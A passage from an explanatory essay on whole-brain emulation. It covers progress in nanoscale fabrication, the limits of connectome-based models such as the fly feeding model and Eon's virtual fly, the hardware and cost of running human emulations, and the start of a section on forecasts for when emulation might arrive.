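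The companion paper *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reliable tool. On bare silicon, the original tool sometimes added carbon and sometimes removed a silicon atom. It produced the intended result only 40 to 60 per cent of the time, which limited the team to about five steps in a row. They replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened its legs, and the new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts. One hundred of those were at 77 degrees above absolute zero, still very cold but much easier to maintain. With 163 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2 per cent. The new tool only removes atoms, though the team used it to clear away stray ones as a first form of error correction.

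These results bear on an old argument about whether machines can control individual chemical reactions by position. Critics of Drexler, most prominently the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley, doubted it, partly because they thought atoms would stick to whatever was holding them. A 2006 review by the US National Academy of Sciences found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, according to GiveWell, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed or error rates of such manufacturing. The essay *Mechanosynthesis* says the experiments in the CBN papers begin to answer the question of control. The papers give measured error rates for a few reactions on clean, cold silicon, but not for a brain-scanning machine.

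Taking apart a frozen brain would be closer to these conditions than sending machines through a living one. In a living brain, the exposed carbon on CBN's tools would react with water or almost anything else it touched. But the CBN team know in advance where nearly every atom on their chip should be. Machines dismantling a brain would have to identify unfamiliar molecules in disordered tissue, which is much harder than adding carbon to a regular crystal.

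### Nanotechnology without advanced AI

Drexler has long preferred the soft route. In 1981 he proposed designing proteins that could act as molecular machinery, but for decades designing proteins was too difficult for the plan to get far. In *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology* (2024), he argued that AI has removed that obstacle, citing AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape, and newer models that design proteins.

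These programs are narrow tools, so a world without advanced AI could keep them. But Drexler also wrote that a long chain of developments remains, from protein engineering through several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck again, and AI to determine how fast it proceeds. If later generations need AI that can plan research and design whole systems, a society that had ruled out such AI would have to rely on human engineers, and nobody knows how long they would take.

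Human teams have moved slowly on the hard route so far. *Frontiers of Longevity Science* traces CBN Nano Technologies to the Nanofactory Corporation, which was already working on the problem in 2008, and says the company completed the move from theory to experiment in 2026. It therefore took about 18 years to reach the point of placing and removing a few atoms. In 2025 the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle founded, announced what it called the first comprehensive description of an experimental path to a working nanofactory, but it has not yet built one.

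More money might help. Richard Jones, a physicist who has criticised parts of Drexler's vision, estimated in GiveWell's 2015 overview that $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. Drexler and a colleague thought a powerful form of nanotechnology might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three experts GiveWell consulted expected it to take longer. That decade has passed without the agreement the forecast assumed.

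Waiting for nanotechnology is a poor choice for an emulation project that could be buying microscopes. Nanoscale probes for studying living brains are a more reasonable investment, because even a crude version could help researchers build better models.

Full molecular nanotechnology could also undermine a ban on AI. Eth points out that nanotechnology research leads to better computer hardware, which every kind of AI needs. A society that developed nanotechnology to make uploading possible would also make advanced AI easier to build in secret.

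## From a brain map to a working mind

Every method of scanning a brain for emulation produces a record of dead tissue at one moment. Modelers can't run a connectome until they add rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs and how its connections change with experience. Many of those rules have to come from experiments on living neurons, so faster scanning does not supply them.

### What the wiring leaves out

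A connectome is in effect a very large table of the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, sometimes with a sign to show whether the first neuron excites or inhibits the second. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that the count doesn't give the strength of a synapse, the delay before a signal arrives, or the electrical properties of the receiving neuron. Modelers often assume that twice as many synapses make a connection twice as strong.

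Much of the brain's chemistry is missing too. Hormones and signalling chemicals such as dopamine can change how the same circuit behaves, which is one reason hungry and full flies react differently to sugar. Zanichelli and colleagues report that scientists have sensors for only a small fraction of the hundreds of such signals in living brains.

A large enough computer doesn't make up for these gaps. Researchers in China have already run a network with as many neurons as a human brain. But according to Schons, they had to extrapolate its wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells.

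### From milliseconds to weeks

The 2026 memo sorts the missing rules by how quickly they act. Slower changes involve more complicated chemistry and are less well understood.

| Timescale | What happens | State of knowledge | Data a modeler needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | Neurons fire in response to their inputs | Good, though the necessary level of detail is unsettled | Wiring, synapse strengths and fast recordings of living neurons |
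| Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds | Synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use | Fairly good | Recordings of synapses during repeated firing |
| Minutes to hours | Synapses change strength more lastingly | Models fit particular laboratory tests | A synapse's strength and chemistry before and after activity |
| Days to weeks | Synapses form and disappear | Poor | The wiring of one brain at several times |

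For decades, scientists have tested the equations for how neurons fire, but they still don't know whether a model can treat a neuron as a single point or must divide it into connected compartments. Dividing it takes roughly 100 times as much computing and requires more measurements of each cell from the scan.

Even getting data on the slower changes is difficult. The microscope methods sharp enough to map a brain destroy the tissue, so researchers can't map a brain, let it learn something and map it again. They can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but those neurons may not behave as they would in a brain.

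The memo's author argues that errors in the learning rules would be especially harmful. Sleep loss and sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair memory, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think, but patients who have lost a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The author infers that moment-to-moment thinking is robust but learning is delicate. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore resemble someone on long-term medication or, at worst, be effectively drunk or insane.

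This evidence is weaker than it looks. A brain-damaged patient's remaining tissue still follows the right rules, whereas a modeling error could affect every neuron at once. Benzodiazepines act on the receptors through which neurons inhibit one another, so their effects suggest that small errors in the fast rules could also do harm.

Most existing models avoid the problem by freezing the synapses. The memo's author thinks an emulation with frozen synapses would stay plausible for minutes at most. Its owner could keep restarting it from the same state, but it could do only tasks that take a few minutes and don't depend on earlier sessions.

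### How much of a living brain anyone has recorded

To set the fast rules, modelers adjust a model until its neurons behave like recorded ones. No laboratory has recorded a whole brain in enough detail to do this for every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues also apply their 90 per cent threshold to recordings. They find none that distinguishes individual spikes (the electrical pulses neurons fire) in that share of any animal's neurons at once.

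The closest attempts to record a whole brain's activity cover about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons. They use calcium imaging, in which active neurons glow under a microscope. This method usually takes between one and 30 images a second, which is too slow to catch every spike. Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond but reach at most a few thousand neurons. The recordings last minutes or hours, a tiny part of an animal's life.

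Schons suggests sampling each neuron 200 times a second. The largest optical recordings in mice sample about a million neurons 20 times a second. Recording a whole brain at his suggested rate would produce 700 times as much data as these recordings for a mouse and 860,000 times as much for a human. Schons expects whole-brain recordings of mammals to remain infeasible in the near term.

Even a complete recording of neural activity might not reveal the right settings, because different combinations can produce the same activity. To tell them apart, researchers have to intervene, for example by switching chosen neurons on or off with light (optogenetics) and watching which other neurons respond.

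### The worm and the zebrafish

The worm *C. elegans* is the standard example of a map that didn't lead to an emulation. Forty years after the first map, researchers have about ten complete connectomes. The most advanced model, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic movements with fixed synapses but cannot learn.

Schons blames a lack of recordings. The best recordings capture half of a worm's neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it crawls. A crawling worm swings its head nearly twice its own width every second and twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow.

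Better recordings may not be enough. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which wiring alone poorly predicted how activity spread through the worm's nervous system, because some signals travel outside synapses. The worm may also be an unusually poor guide to larger brains, since most of its neurons don't fire spikes.

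Zebrafish larvae are easier to record because so much of their brain is visible under a microscope. *ZAPBench* (2025) is a public benchmark for predicting activity across a zebrafish's brain from earlier activity. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva while it performed behavioural tasks, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope.

When Schons wrote, proofreaders were still correcting the fish's wiring map, which the team expected to finish in 2026. With the map, modelers could measure how much the wiring improves their predictions for the same animal. Since a mere simulation could also predict well, Zanichelli and colleagues want tests that compare the model with the animal on behaviour and on the response to switching neurons on or off.

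### What a fly's wiring can predict

The best evidence that wiring alone can predict something useful comes from the fruit fly. Shiu and colleagues built a model of 127,400 neurons from the connectome of a female fly and software's predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. Each neuron has a voltage *v* that changes according to

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

where *g* is recent input from other neurons, *V_rest* is the resting voltage and *T* is 20 milliseconds. Without input, the voltage drifts back to rest. If it rises 7 millivolts above rest, the neuron fires and changes *g* in every neuron it connects to, by 0.275 millivolts per synapse. That last figure was the only one the researchers adjusted. They took the rest from earlier studies and gave every neuron the same values.

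The researchers first tested the model on feeding. When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, activity reached MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis to eat. MN9 fired in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled ones.

The researchers then compared the model with live flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and ten did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but four of them also made the proboscis extend. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. But only 14 types had any effect, so predicting "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent. Finding ten of those 14 with one false alarm is more impressive. Of all 164 predictions the researchers could test, 91 per cent agreed with experiments. Without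 the 106-type comparison, the figure was 84 per cent.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that they would suppress feeding, though less strongly than the neurons that detect bitter tastes. In live flies, activating Ir94e neurons reduced the response to weak sugar, but only activating the bitter neurons abolished the response to strong sugar.

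The model also made an accurate prediction about grooming. Two groups of touch neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Those counts suggest that both groups would activate the neuron, but the model predicted that only the first would do so strongly, and recordings from live flies confirmed this. In the model, the second group also activated three inhibitory neurons that cancelled its effect.

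The model's failures mostly involved things it leaves out. Its neurons are silent until something activates them, so it can't show the effect of suppressing a neuron that is normally active. It also missed the role of a cell type called Usnea, which live flies need for feeding. When the researchers blocked a gene that neurons need to make neuropeptides, which are signalling molecules, flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off. This suggests that Usnea probably works partly through chemicals that the wiring map does not show.

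Feeding and grooming are inborn reflexes, and the model cannot learn. Mineault notes that wiring varies little between flies and determines much of what a fly's brain does, whereas learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. Synapse counts are therefore much less likely to predict an engineer's skills than to predict a fly's feeding reflex.

### Eon's uploaded fly

On 7 March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and ate. The next day the company announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, according to Троицкий вариант's *Муха на экране* ("The fly on the screen"). In the announcement, as copied on Human Progress, Eon attributes the behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon planned to emulate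 a mouse brain within two years.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest. It describes combining published parts. The main brain model is the one by Shiu, who now leads engineering at Eon, and the body is a physics simulation called NeuroMechFly. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body to the brain model and commands back to the body.

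| Part of the demonstration | What the wiring contributed | What the engineers added or trained |
|---|---|---|
| Eating | The path from taste neurons to the motor neuron MN9 | The link from MN9 to the virtual body |
| Grooming | The path from touch neurons to neurons that trigger grooming | Leg movements trained to imitate real flies |
| Steering and speed | Activity in a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain | How strongly each one affects the body, set by hand |
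| Walking | No part of the leg coordination | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Vision | The structure of a separate visual model | Settings fitted by training, with little effect on behaviour |

The lifelike walking in the video is poor evidence about the brain model. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes an earlier virtual fly that walked and flew under the control of an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies.

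About two weeks after Eon's video, Brunton's laboratory at the University of Washington posted a more pointed demonstration, *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026). The team connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly, feeding signals from the fly's body into the worm's sensory neurons at random. They then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The fly walked realistically, even though a worm's nervous system has no legs to control.

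They argue that a randomly connected network would have done just as well, because all the learning happened in the added part. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* found the evidence for the paper's basic point solid but asked for more analysis.

Eon's fly is less arbitrary than the sphinx because it uses neurons that experiments have linked to turning, grooming and eating. But a convincing test would shuffle the wiring and see which behaviours disappeared. Shiu and colleagues did this with the brain model alone, and Eon's account reports no such test for the fly with a body. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the Janelia researcher Srinivas Turaga said that any random network attached to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu agreed that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or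 an embodied model.

The announcement also credited the brain model with 95 per cent accuracy. *Муха на экране* notes that this figure is not in the 2024 paper. It may come from the 101 correct predictions out of 106, but those predictions were about one movement of the proboscis. By mid-October 2026 Eon had not published a peer-reviewed paper on the embodied fly.

The mouse target would require an emulation by about March 2028, but even Schons's optimistic plan would take about five years just to map a mouse's brain. Eon might run a model with 70 million neurons and estimated wiring by that date, but it wouldn't be a copy of a mouse's brain. Eon raised $3.5 million in December 2025, but Schons expects the first convincing mouse emulation to cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s.

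### Demonstrations with the male fly map

The male fly connectome that Januszewski and Jain presented in September 2026 fills one of the gaps in Eon's model. It has about 166,700 neurons and includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Modelers can use it to trace commands from the brain to the legs' motor neurons, but they still have to work out how those neurons move the muscles.

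Within days, people were posting videos in which the fly's brain seemed to play the virtual-reality game Beat Saber, run Doom or control a robot. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find, and most lacked a complete loop in which the fly's senses drove its brain and its brain drove its movements. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said it was overtrained on one song and couldn't play others, so it was hardly using what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome or altered the connectome itself through training. Mineault thinks the wiring is irrelevant in such cases, because training could have produced the behaviour without it.

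Some scientific models also combine a connectome with training. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, gave an artificial controller the structure of an adult fly's connectome and trained it to move a virtual body. Its success shows that a network with this structure can learn the task, but not that it works the way a fly's brain does.

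Training can still help to fill gaps if researchers then test the model on something it wasn't trained to reproduce. The visual model that Eon borrowed was tested this way. Its developers kept the wiring fixed, trained the unknown settings on a motion-detection task and compared the resulting activity with recordings they had not used in training. *Муха на экране* reports that the model matched the results of about 25 independent studies. The wiring ruled out most of the possible settings, and the task helped to choose among the rest. Again, though, the model covers fast responses and not learning.

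### What experiments on learning rules might cost

The memo proposes measuring the learning rules directly. Technicians would grow human neurons from stem cells, stimulate them in a chosen way, preserve them at a set moment and label their molecules. Each measurement might cost $30 to $100 and would show only one moment, because preserving the cell kills it. A million measurements would cost about $100 million and take 60 microscopes a year. A hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, more than the memo's $4 billion for an optimised scan. These are rough figures from one of the memo's appendices.

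Nobody knows which number is closer to the truth. To use invented figures, if researchers had to test 1,000 types of neuron under every combination of ten chemical conditions, ten input patterns and ten points in time, they would need a million measurements. If two more factors mattered, each with ten possible values, they would need 100 million. Because people's genes affect how they learn, researchers might also have to repeat some experiments for each new volunteer.

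Computer simulations could replace some of the experiments by tracking the molecules inside a single synapse. They show a change from start to finish instead of at one moment, but at $20,000 to $2 million each, they are far too expensive to run by the million. Cheaper methods could solve this, but the memo relies mainly on superhuman AI to find them.

### Time that microscopes cannot save

Money can pay for many of these experiments at once, but each batch of neurons takes one to three months to mature. Testing the finished model could take much longer, because small errors in learning rules compound. Suppose a mistake makes certain synapses grow 0.1 per cent too strong each day. The error would be too small to notice after an hour, but it would reach 3 per cent after a month and 44 per cent after a year. A model could therefore pass every test in its first week but become useless before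 finishing a long project.

To catch such errors, researchers would have to extend their comparisons with living animals from days or weeks to months. They could save some time by recording the animals in advance and testing several versions of the model against the same records. If the model ran at five times natural speed, the fastest the memo's author considers plausible, a six-month test would take about five weeks. But each failure would still require another round of animal trials.

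A destructive scan also prevents researchers from comparing an emulation with the living original, which would be the best test. They couldn't see what a scanned mouse would have learned next. They could compare its emulation with other mice, but normal differences between animals might hide a small error. For a human emulation, they could check old memories and skills against records made before the scan, but not how the same person would have developed over the following year. An employer might accept this uncertainty if the emulation kept doing good work, but only a long trial would show whether it did.

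### Inferring function from structure

Supporters of emulation don't expect to measure everything in a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues propose recording neural activity in small animals and mapping the same animals' brains, then using the results to learn how a neuron's shape, connections and molecules predict its behaviour. Modelers could then apply those findings to a scan of a much larger brain. Preserved tissue doesn't move or change, so a project can label and image as much of it as it can afford.

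If this worked, the lack of whole-brain recordings in humans would matter much less. The visual model and the feeding predictions suggest it can work for fast activity in flies. Zanichelli and colleagues still list it as unsolved, and Schons calls it promising but speculative. He thinks studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show how much data a mammal would require. Relationships learned from fish or flies might not hold for human neurons.

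Learning rules are harder to infer, because the small-animal data would have to include the same neurons before and after learning. The molecules that change synapses might provide clues, but researchers would first have to identify and label the ones that matter. Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years if the necessary funding and technical advances come. A fruit fly can learn and lives for only a couple of months, so researchers could test whether a fly emulation kept learning correctly over a whole lifetime.

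## How much work emulations could do, and at what cost

Even if a human emulation worked perfectly, the computer to run it would cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour, according to the 2026 memo. The explosion of copied workers that Robin Hanson describes requires that cost to be below a worker's wage. The gap is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much of the brain's detail a model can leave out. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the 2008 roadmap's estimates of the computing needed to emulate a human brain ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 arithmetic operations a second.

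### Arithmetic, memory and traffic

Emulation can take surprisingly little computation. For the simplest spiking neurons, like those in the fly feeding model, Zanichelli and colleagues give 4 to 40 operations per neuron for each millisecond of activity. Running 86 billion of these neurons in real time would take between 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^15 operations a second. An H100, the Nvidia chip that the memo uses as its unit, can do about 1.3 × 10^14 of the irregular operations used in brain models each second, so 3 to 26 H100s could in principle be enough.

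Storing the connections takes far more chips. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and the number of chips needed to hold them is

chips = synapses × bytes per synapse / memory per chip

*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) uses seven bytes per synapse: four for its strength, one for the signal delay and two to identify the receiving neuron. At that rate, a human brain's synapses would fill about 15,000 H100 GPUs, which have 80 gigabytes of fast memory each. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest neuron models would take about 20,000 GPUs, compared with 20 for a mouse brain. He adds that the GPUs would spend most of their time moving data.

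The memo's estimate is for more detailed neurons, each with five connected compartments. If the computer updated every synapse 10,000 times a second, it would need 400,000 to 1 million H100s. But nearly all those updates would be unnecessary, since neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, which reduces the arithmetic to what about 5,000 H100s could handle. It saves no memory, because an idle synapse takes up as much space as an active one. With the extra data synapses need to learn, the model would fill the memory of about 40,000 H100s.

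The memo reaches its central figure of 20,000 by deleting roughly half the synapses, weakest first, and its lowest figure of 10,000 by deleting more. Nobody has validated these deletions on a detailed brain model. An emulation that has to keep learning might need its weak synapses, since some may be about to strengthen. Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that event-driven methods save less in densely connected, highly active networks, and that most simulation software doesn't yet support them.

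Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* gives a far lower estimate. He thought 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. One H100 can reach that speed on the kind of arithmetic AI uses, while the kind brain models use would take about eight. But his estimate allows for any method of doing those tasks, and a program that reproduces the brain's own workings might need thousands of times as much hardware.

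Chips also have to send each other spikes, which make very small messages. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *CerebroSim* that messages in a human-sized simulation averaged 357 bytes, but links between computers work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. They had to bundle the messages to avoid wasting most of the network's capacity. Communication tends to become more of a bottleneck as chips improve. Zanichelli and colleagues report that in recent decades peak processing speed has grown 3-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold, and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold.

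### Simulations the size of a brain

Schons considers a simulation at Fudan University in Shanghai the closest anyone has come to a true human brain model. In it, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*) simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,012 GPUs. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, 79 seconds at 15 and 119 seconds at 30. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time comes from the highest firing rate. Real cortical neurons fire at rates closer to 7 times a second, so 1/65 is a fairer figure. At that speed, an hour of brain activity would take about 900,000 GPU-hours.

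The Fudan model had 47.8 trillion synapses, less than a third of the memo's figure for a human brain, and left out signal delays and learning. The team tested it by using it to predict how pleasant one of the researchers had found 30 pictures. They set the activity in the model's visual area from scans of his brain, let the activity spread, and converted the result into ratings with a formula trained on his real brain activity. The predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with his actual ratings, but they depended on a living person having already looked at the pictures.

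Feng and colleagues ran the same number of simple neurons with 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. To save memory, their program regenerates a neuron's connections from a seed number whenever that neuron fires, instead of storing them. This works because the model's wiring is random within statistical rules. Together with a more compact index, this method cut memory use by 78 per cent in a test. An emulation couldn't use it, because its wiring would come from a scan of a real brain and would change as it learned. Feng and colleagues left out learning because they thought biologists knew too little to specify its rules for a whole brain.

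Simulating neurons in more detail takes far more hardware. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of a mouse's cortex that ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. According to Feng and colleagues, it used 145,728 computing nodes for 9 million neurons, or about 60 neurons per node. The Fudan model had about 6 million neurons per GPU, roughly 100,000 times as many, though the machines are too different for an exact comparison.

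| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Type of neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-sized, Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | Simple |
| Human-sized, Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | Simple |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | Detailed |
| Small patch of cortex, Schöfmann and colleagues | 77,169 | 300 million | 4 chips | Simple |

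Researchers at Jülich in Germany are planning another simulation the size of a human brain, on the JUPITER supercomputer. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, quotes Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, who cautions that matching the brain's size is not enough to simulate the brain.

### The price of an hour's work

The cost of an emulation's work depends on its hardware and its speed:

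cost per person-hour = chips × price per chip-hour / speed

At the memo's assumed price of $2 an hour per H100, renting 20,000 of them costs $40,000 an hour. A person-hour of work therefore costs $40,000 if the emulation runs at human speed and $8,000 if it runs five times faster. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation is 40 to 200 times as expensive.

The memo's author thinks the limit is about five times human speed. The model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and every chip has to finish its step and exchange spikes before any can start the next. At five times human speed, each step can last only 20 microseconds. The 20,000 chips would need about 11 microseconds to update the neurons, leaving about 9 for synapses and messages. At ten times human speed, updating the neurons alone would take longer than the step. At 100 times, a step would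 last one microsecond, about the time Feng and colleagues measured for a message to make one hop across LineShine's network.

Even five times human speed may be too optimistic. According to the memo's appendix, chips reading scattered data reach only 10 to 30 per cent of their peak memory bandwidth. At those rates, 20,000 H100s could supply data fast enough for only about one to three times human speed, if neurons fire once a second on average and the project has deleted half the synapses. At three times human speed, a person-hour would cost about $13,000.

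Small models can run much faster. Schöfmann and colleagues ran their patch of cortex at 22.7 times real speed on four chips made by Graphcore, a record for that model. On eight chips, their best speed fell to 15.6 times, because keeping this model's data close together helps more than adding processors. They say researchers in the field hope to reach 100 times real speed, which would make it practical to study learning over hours or days. Nobody has come close to real speed with a human-sized model.

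Electricity could also be expensive. Schöfmann and colleagues measured about 13 billionths of a joule for each spike delivered to a synapse. At that efficiency, an emulated human brain with 170 trillion synapses, each receiving one spike a second, would use 2.2 megawatts, while a living brain uses 20 watts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $220 an hour, slightly more than the professional. Sending spikes across a much larger machine would probably take more energy, as would simulating neurons in more detail.

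### When an emulation might cost no more than a person

If computing costs halved every two years, the 40-fold gap would close in about 11 years and the 200-fold gap in about 15. Energy use has recently improved faster than that. In a comparison by Schöfmann and colleagues, the energy per delivered spike fell from about 600 billionths of a joule on a 2019 system to 13 on their own, though the measurements cover different parts of each machine. Memory has improved more slowly than processors. If costs fell only as fast as memory bandwidth has grown, closing the gaps would take about 16 to 23 years.

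Those years count from now, so if the first human emulation is still 20 or 30 years away, computers may be cheap enough when it arrives. Computer prices could fall considerably more slowly if the world held AI back, because demand for AI pays for much of the work on better chips.

A severe shortage of skilled people would bring parity closer by raising wages. If an hour of a senior professional's time cost $1,000, emulations would have to become only 8 to 40 times cheaper, which would take about 6 to 11 years if their cost halved every two years. People who needed the professional's help during those years would still face the shortage.

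### Filling a shortage of researchers

The number of chips needed is a separate problem from their price. Suppose the world has about ten million researchers and needs that number to double every 13 years. It would need about 550,000 more in the first year. If these new researchers were all emulations working at human speed for human hours, and each ran on its own 20,000 H100-equivalents, they would need 11 billion H100-equivalents in total.

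Emulations could do much more work if they ran faster and for longer. One that worked at five times human speed around the clock would do 840 person-hours of work a week, as much as 21 people working 40 hours each. About 26,000 emulations could then fill the gap, using 520 million H100-equivalents. The memo projects a world stock of 40 million by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027. Meeting one year's growth in the need for researchers would therefore take 13 times the stock projected for the end of 2026. If the need grew by only 3 per cent a year, it would still take about seven times that stock.

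The 2026 stock of chips could run 2,000 emulations, which would do the work of about 42,000 full-time researchers at best. Renting the chips would cost about $700 billion a year, or $17 million per researcher.

The assumption that emulations would never rest is generous. A faithful copy of a brain would probably need sleep, since the brain consolidates memories during sleep. If each emulation slept a third of the time, the same work would require nearly 800 million chips instead of 520 million. Restarting an emulation from a saved, rested state would avoid the sleep but erase whatever it had learned since that state was saved.

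Emulations look more useful for a small, urgent shortage. One per cent of the 2026 stock could run 20 emulations, which could do the work of about 420 full-time specialists. This would cost around $7 billion a year, which a government might pay in an epidemic if the specialists were scarce enough and more of their thinking would speed up the response.

### Making each copy cheaper

Better hardware is the most obvious way to reduce these costs. AI chips are a poor fit for emulation, which needs a lot of memory but can't use the circuits that make the chips fast at AI. Hardware with more memory and less processing power might be much cheaper. But even if memory were free, the arithmetic in the memo's detailed model would occupy about 5,000 H100s and cost $10,000 an hour at human speed. Simpler neuron models would remove most of that arithmetic, so combining them with cheap memory would save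 far more than either would alone.

Existing special-purpose machines don't solve the memory problem. The Graphcore chips that Schöfmann and colleagues used are fast because each processor has its own memory beside it, but that memory is small. Four chips held 300 million synapses, so a human brain would need more than 2 million chips. Intel's Hala Point, which uses chips designed to work somewhat like neurons, holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A human brain would need about 75 of these machines for its neurons, but about 1,300 for its synapses. Schöfmann and colleagues note that such chips also restrict the kinds of neuron and synapse a modeler can use.

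Engineers could also use distillation, training a smaller neural network to imitate a larger model. They might copy an emulation one brain region at a time, or train a single network on everything it does. The memo's author thinks this could work for the next few seconds of someone's behaviour but doubts that it would capture how a person's thoughts and memories develop over months or years. To learn that, the network might need examples from an emulation that had been running for just as long. At the memo's prices, each year of an emulation's experience would cost $70–350 million to produce, which a project could afford if it spread the cost over thousands of cheap copies.

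A distilled copy might no longer be an emulation, though. Like the model trained on a diary, it could fail on new problems, and a law against advanced AI might forbid it. Distillation also requires a working emulation, so it can make later workers cheaper but can't make the first emulation arrive sooner.

Projects could also copy only exceptionally productive people. At $8,000 an hour, an emulation working full-time would cost about $16 million a year, and a few executives, traders and engineers already earn that much. Customers might pay for copies of these people long before they would pay for copies of ordinary professionals. In the researcher example, if each copied researcher did ten times as much useful work as an average one, the work would require 52 million chips instead of 520 million. Using the memo's lowest figure of 10,000 chips per emulation would halve that to 26 million, less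 than the projected stock for 2026.

So emulations could fill the gap with that year's chips, but only if several untested assumptions were all right. The emulations would have to run at five times human speed without sleep, keep their skills after losing most of their synapses, and stay ten times as productive as ordinary researchers even when thousands of them worked on related problems. The last assumption is especially doubtful because copies of the same person would tend to have the same ideas.

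### Hanson's em economy

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson developed his 1994 scenario into a detailed picture of a world run by emulations, which he calls ems. He expected their economy to double roughly every month, whereas the world economy now takes more than a decade. One of his reasons is that growth sped up enormously when people took up farming and again when they built industry, and another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to weeks or months.

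His other reason is that there eventually aren't enough skilled people to use extra machines, a shortage that would disappear if factories could make workers as fast as they make machines. Hanson also expected a typical em to run about a thousand times as fast as a human, far above the memo's limit of five times.

In the researcher example, if hardware doubled every month, capacity would grow from 2,000 emulations to 550,000 in about eight months. If it doubled every two years, that growth would take about 16 years. Even very fast emulations would have to wait for chip factories and power stations, so monthly doubling seems optimistic for the early stages, when nearly all of the world's industry would still run at human pace.

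This growth could not begin at the memo's prices, because an emulation earning $200 an hour would bring in only half a cent for every dollar spent on it. Hanson's numbers worked because he assumed far better computers. The brain of the tiny, fast upload in his 1994 essay used only about 16 watts. At the efficiency Schöfmann and colleagues measured, each second of thought would take about 36 million times as much energy.

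Whether Hanson's picture or the memo's is right depends on how much hardware it takes to produce an hour of useful thought. At $2 per chip-hour, an emulation doing $200-an-hour work at human speed breaks even if it needs 100 H100s. The memo's estimates are 100 to 400 times that number, and Carlsmith's is less than a tenth of it. Cheaper chips or higher wages would raise the break-even number. But the largest uncertainty is how much detail modelers can remove before an emulation loses its skills or its ability to learn. Researchers could start to find out by simplifying an emulation of a fly or a mouse step by step until it stopped behaving like the animal.

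## Which comes first, emulation or advanced AI

Most forecasts for a human emulation fall between the late 2040s and the end of the century, and most forecasts for advanced AI are earlier. If AI comes first and people are free to use it, it could relieve a shortage of skilled minds long before the first emulation is ready. Emulation would therefore matter for skilled work mainly if AI research stalled or governments held it back.

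### Forecasts for emulation

The 1999 date of 2040 for the first upload had no traceable source. Fifteen years later Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, published a forecast with a written method. He assumed that emulation arrives when the slowest of three things is ready:

arrival date = latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

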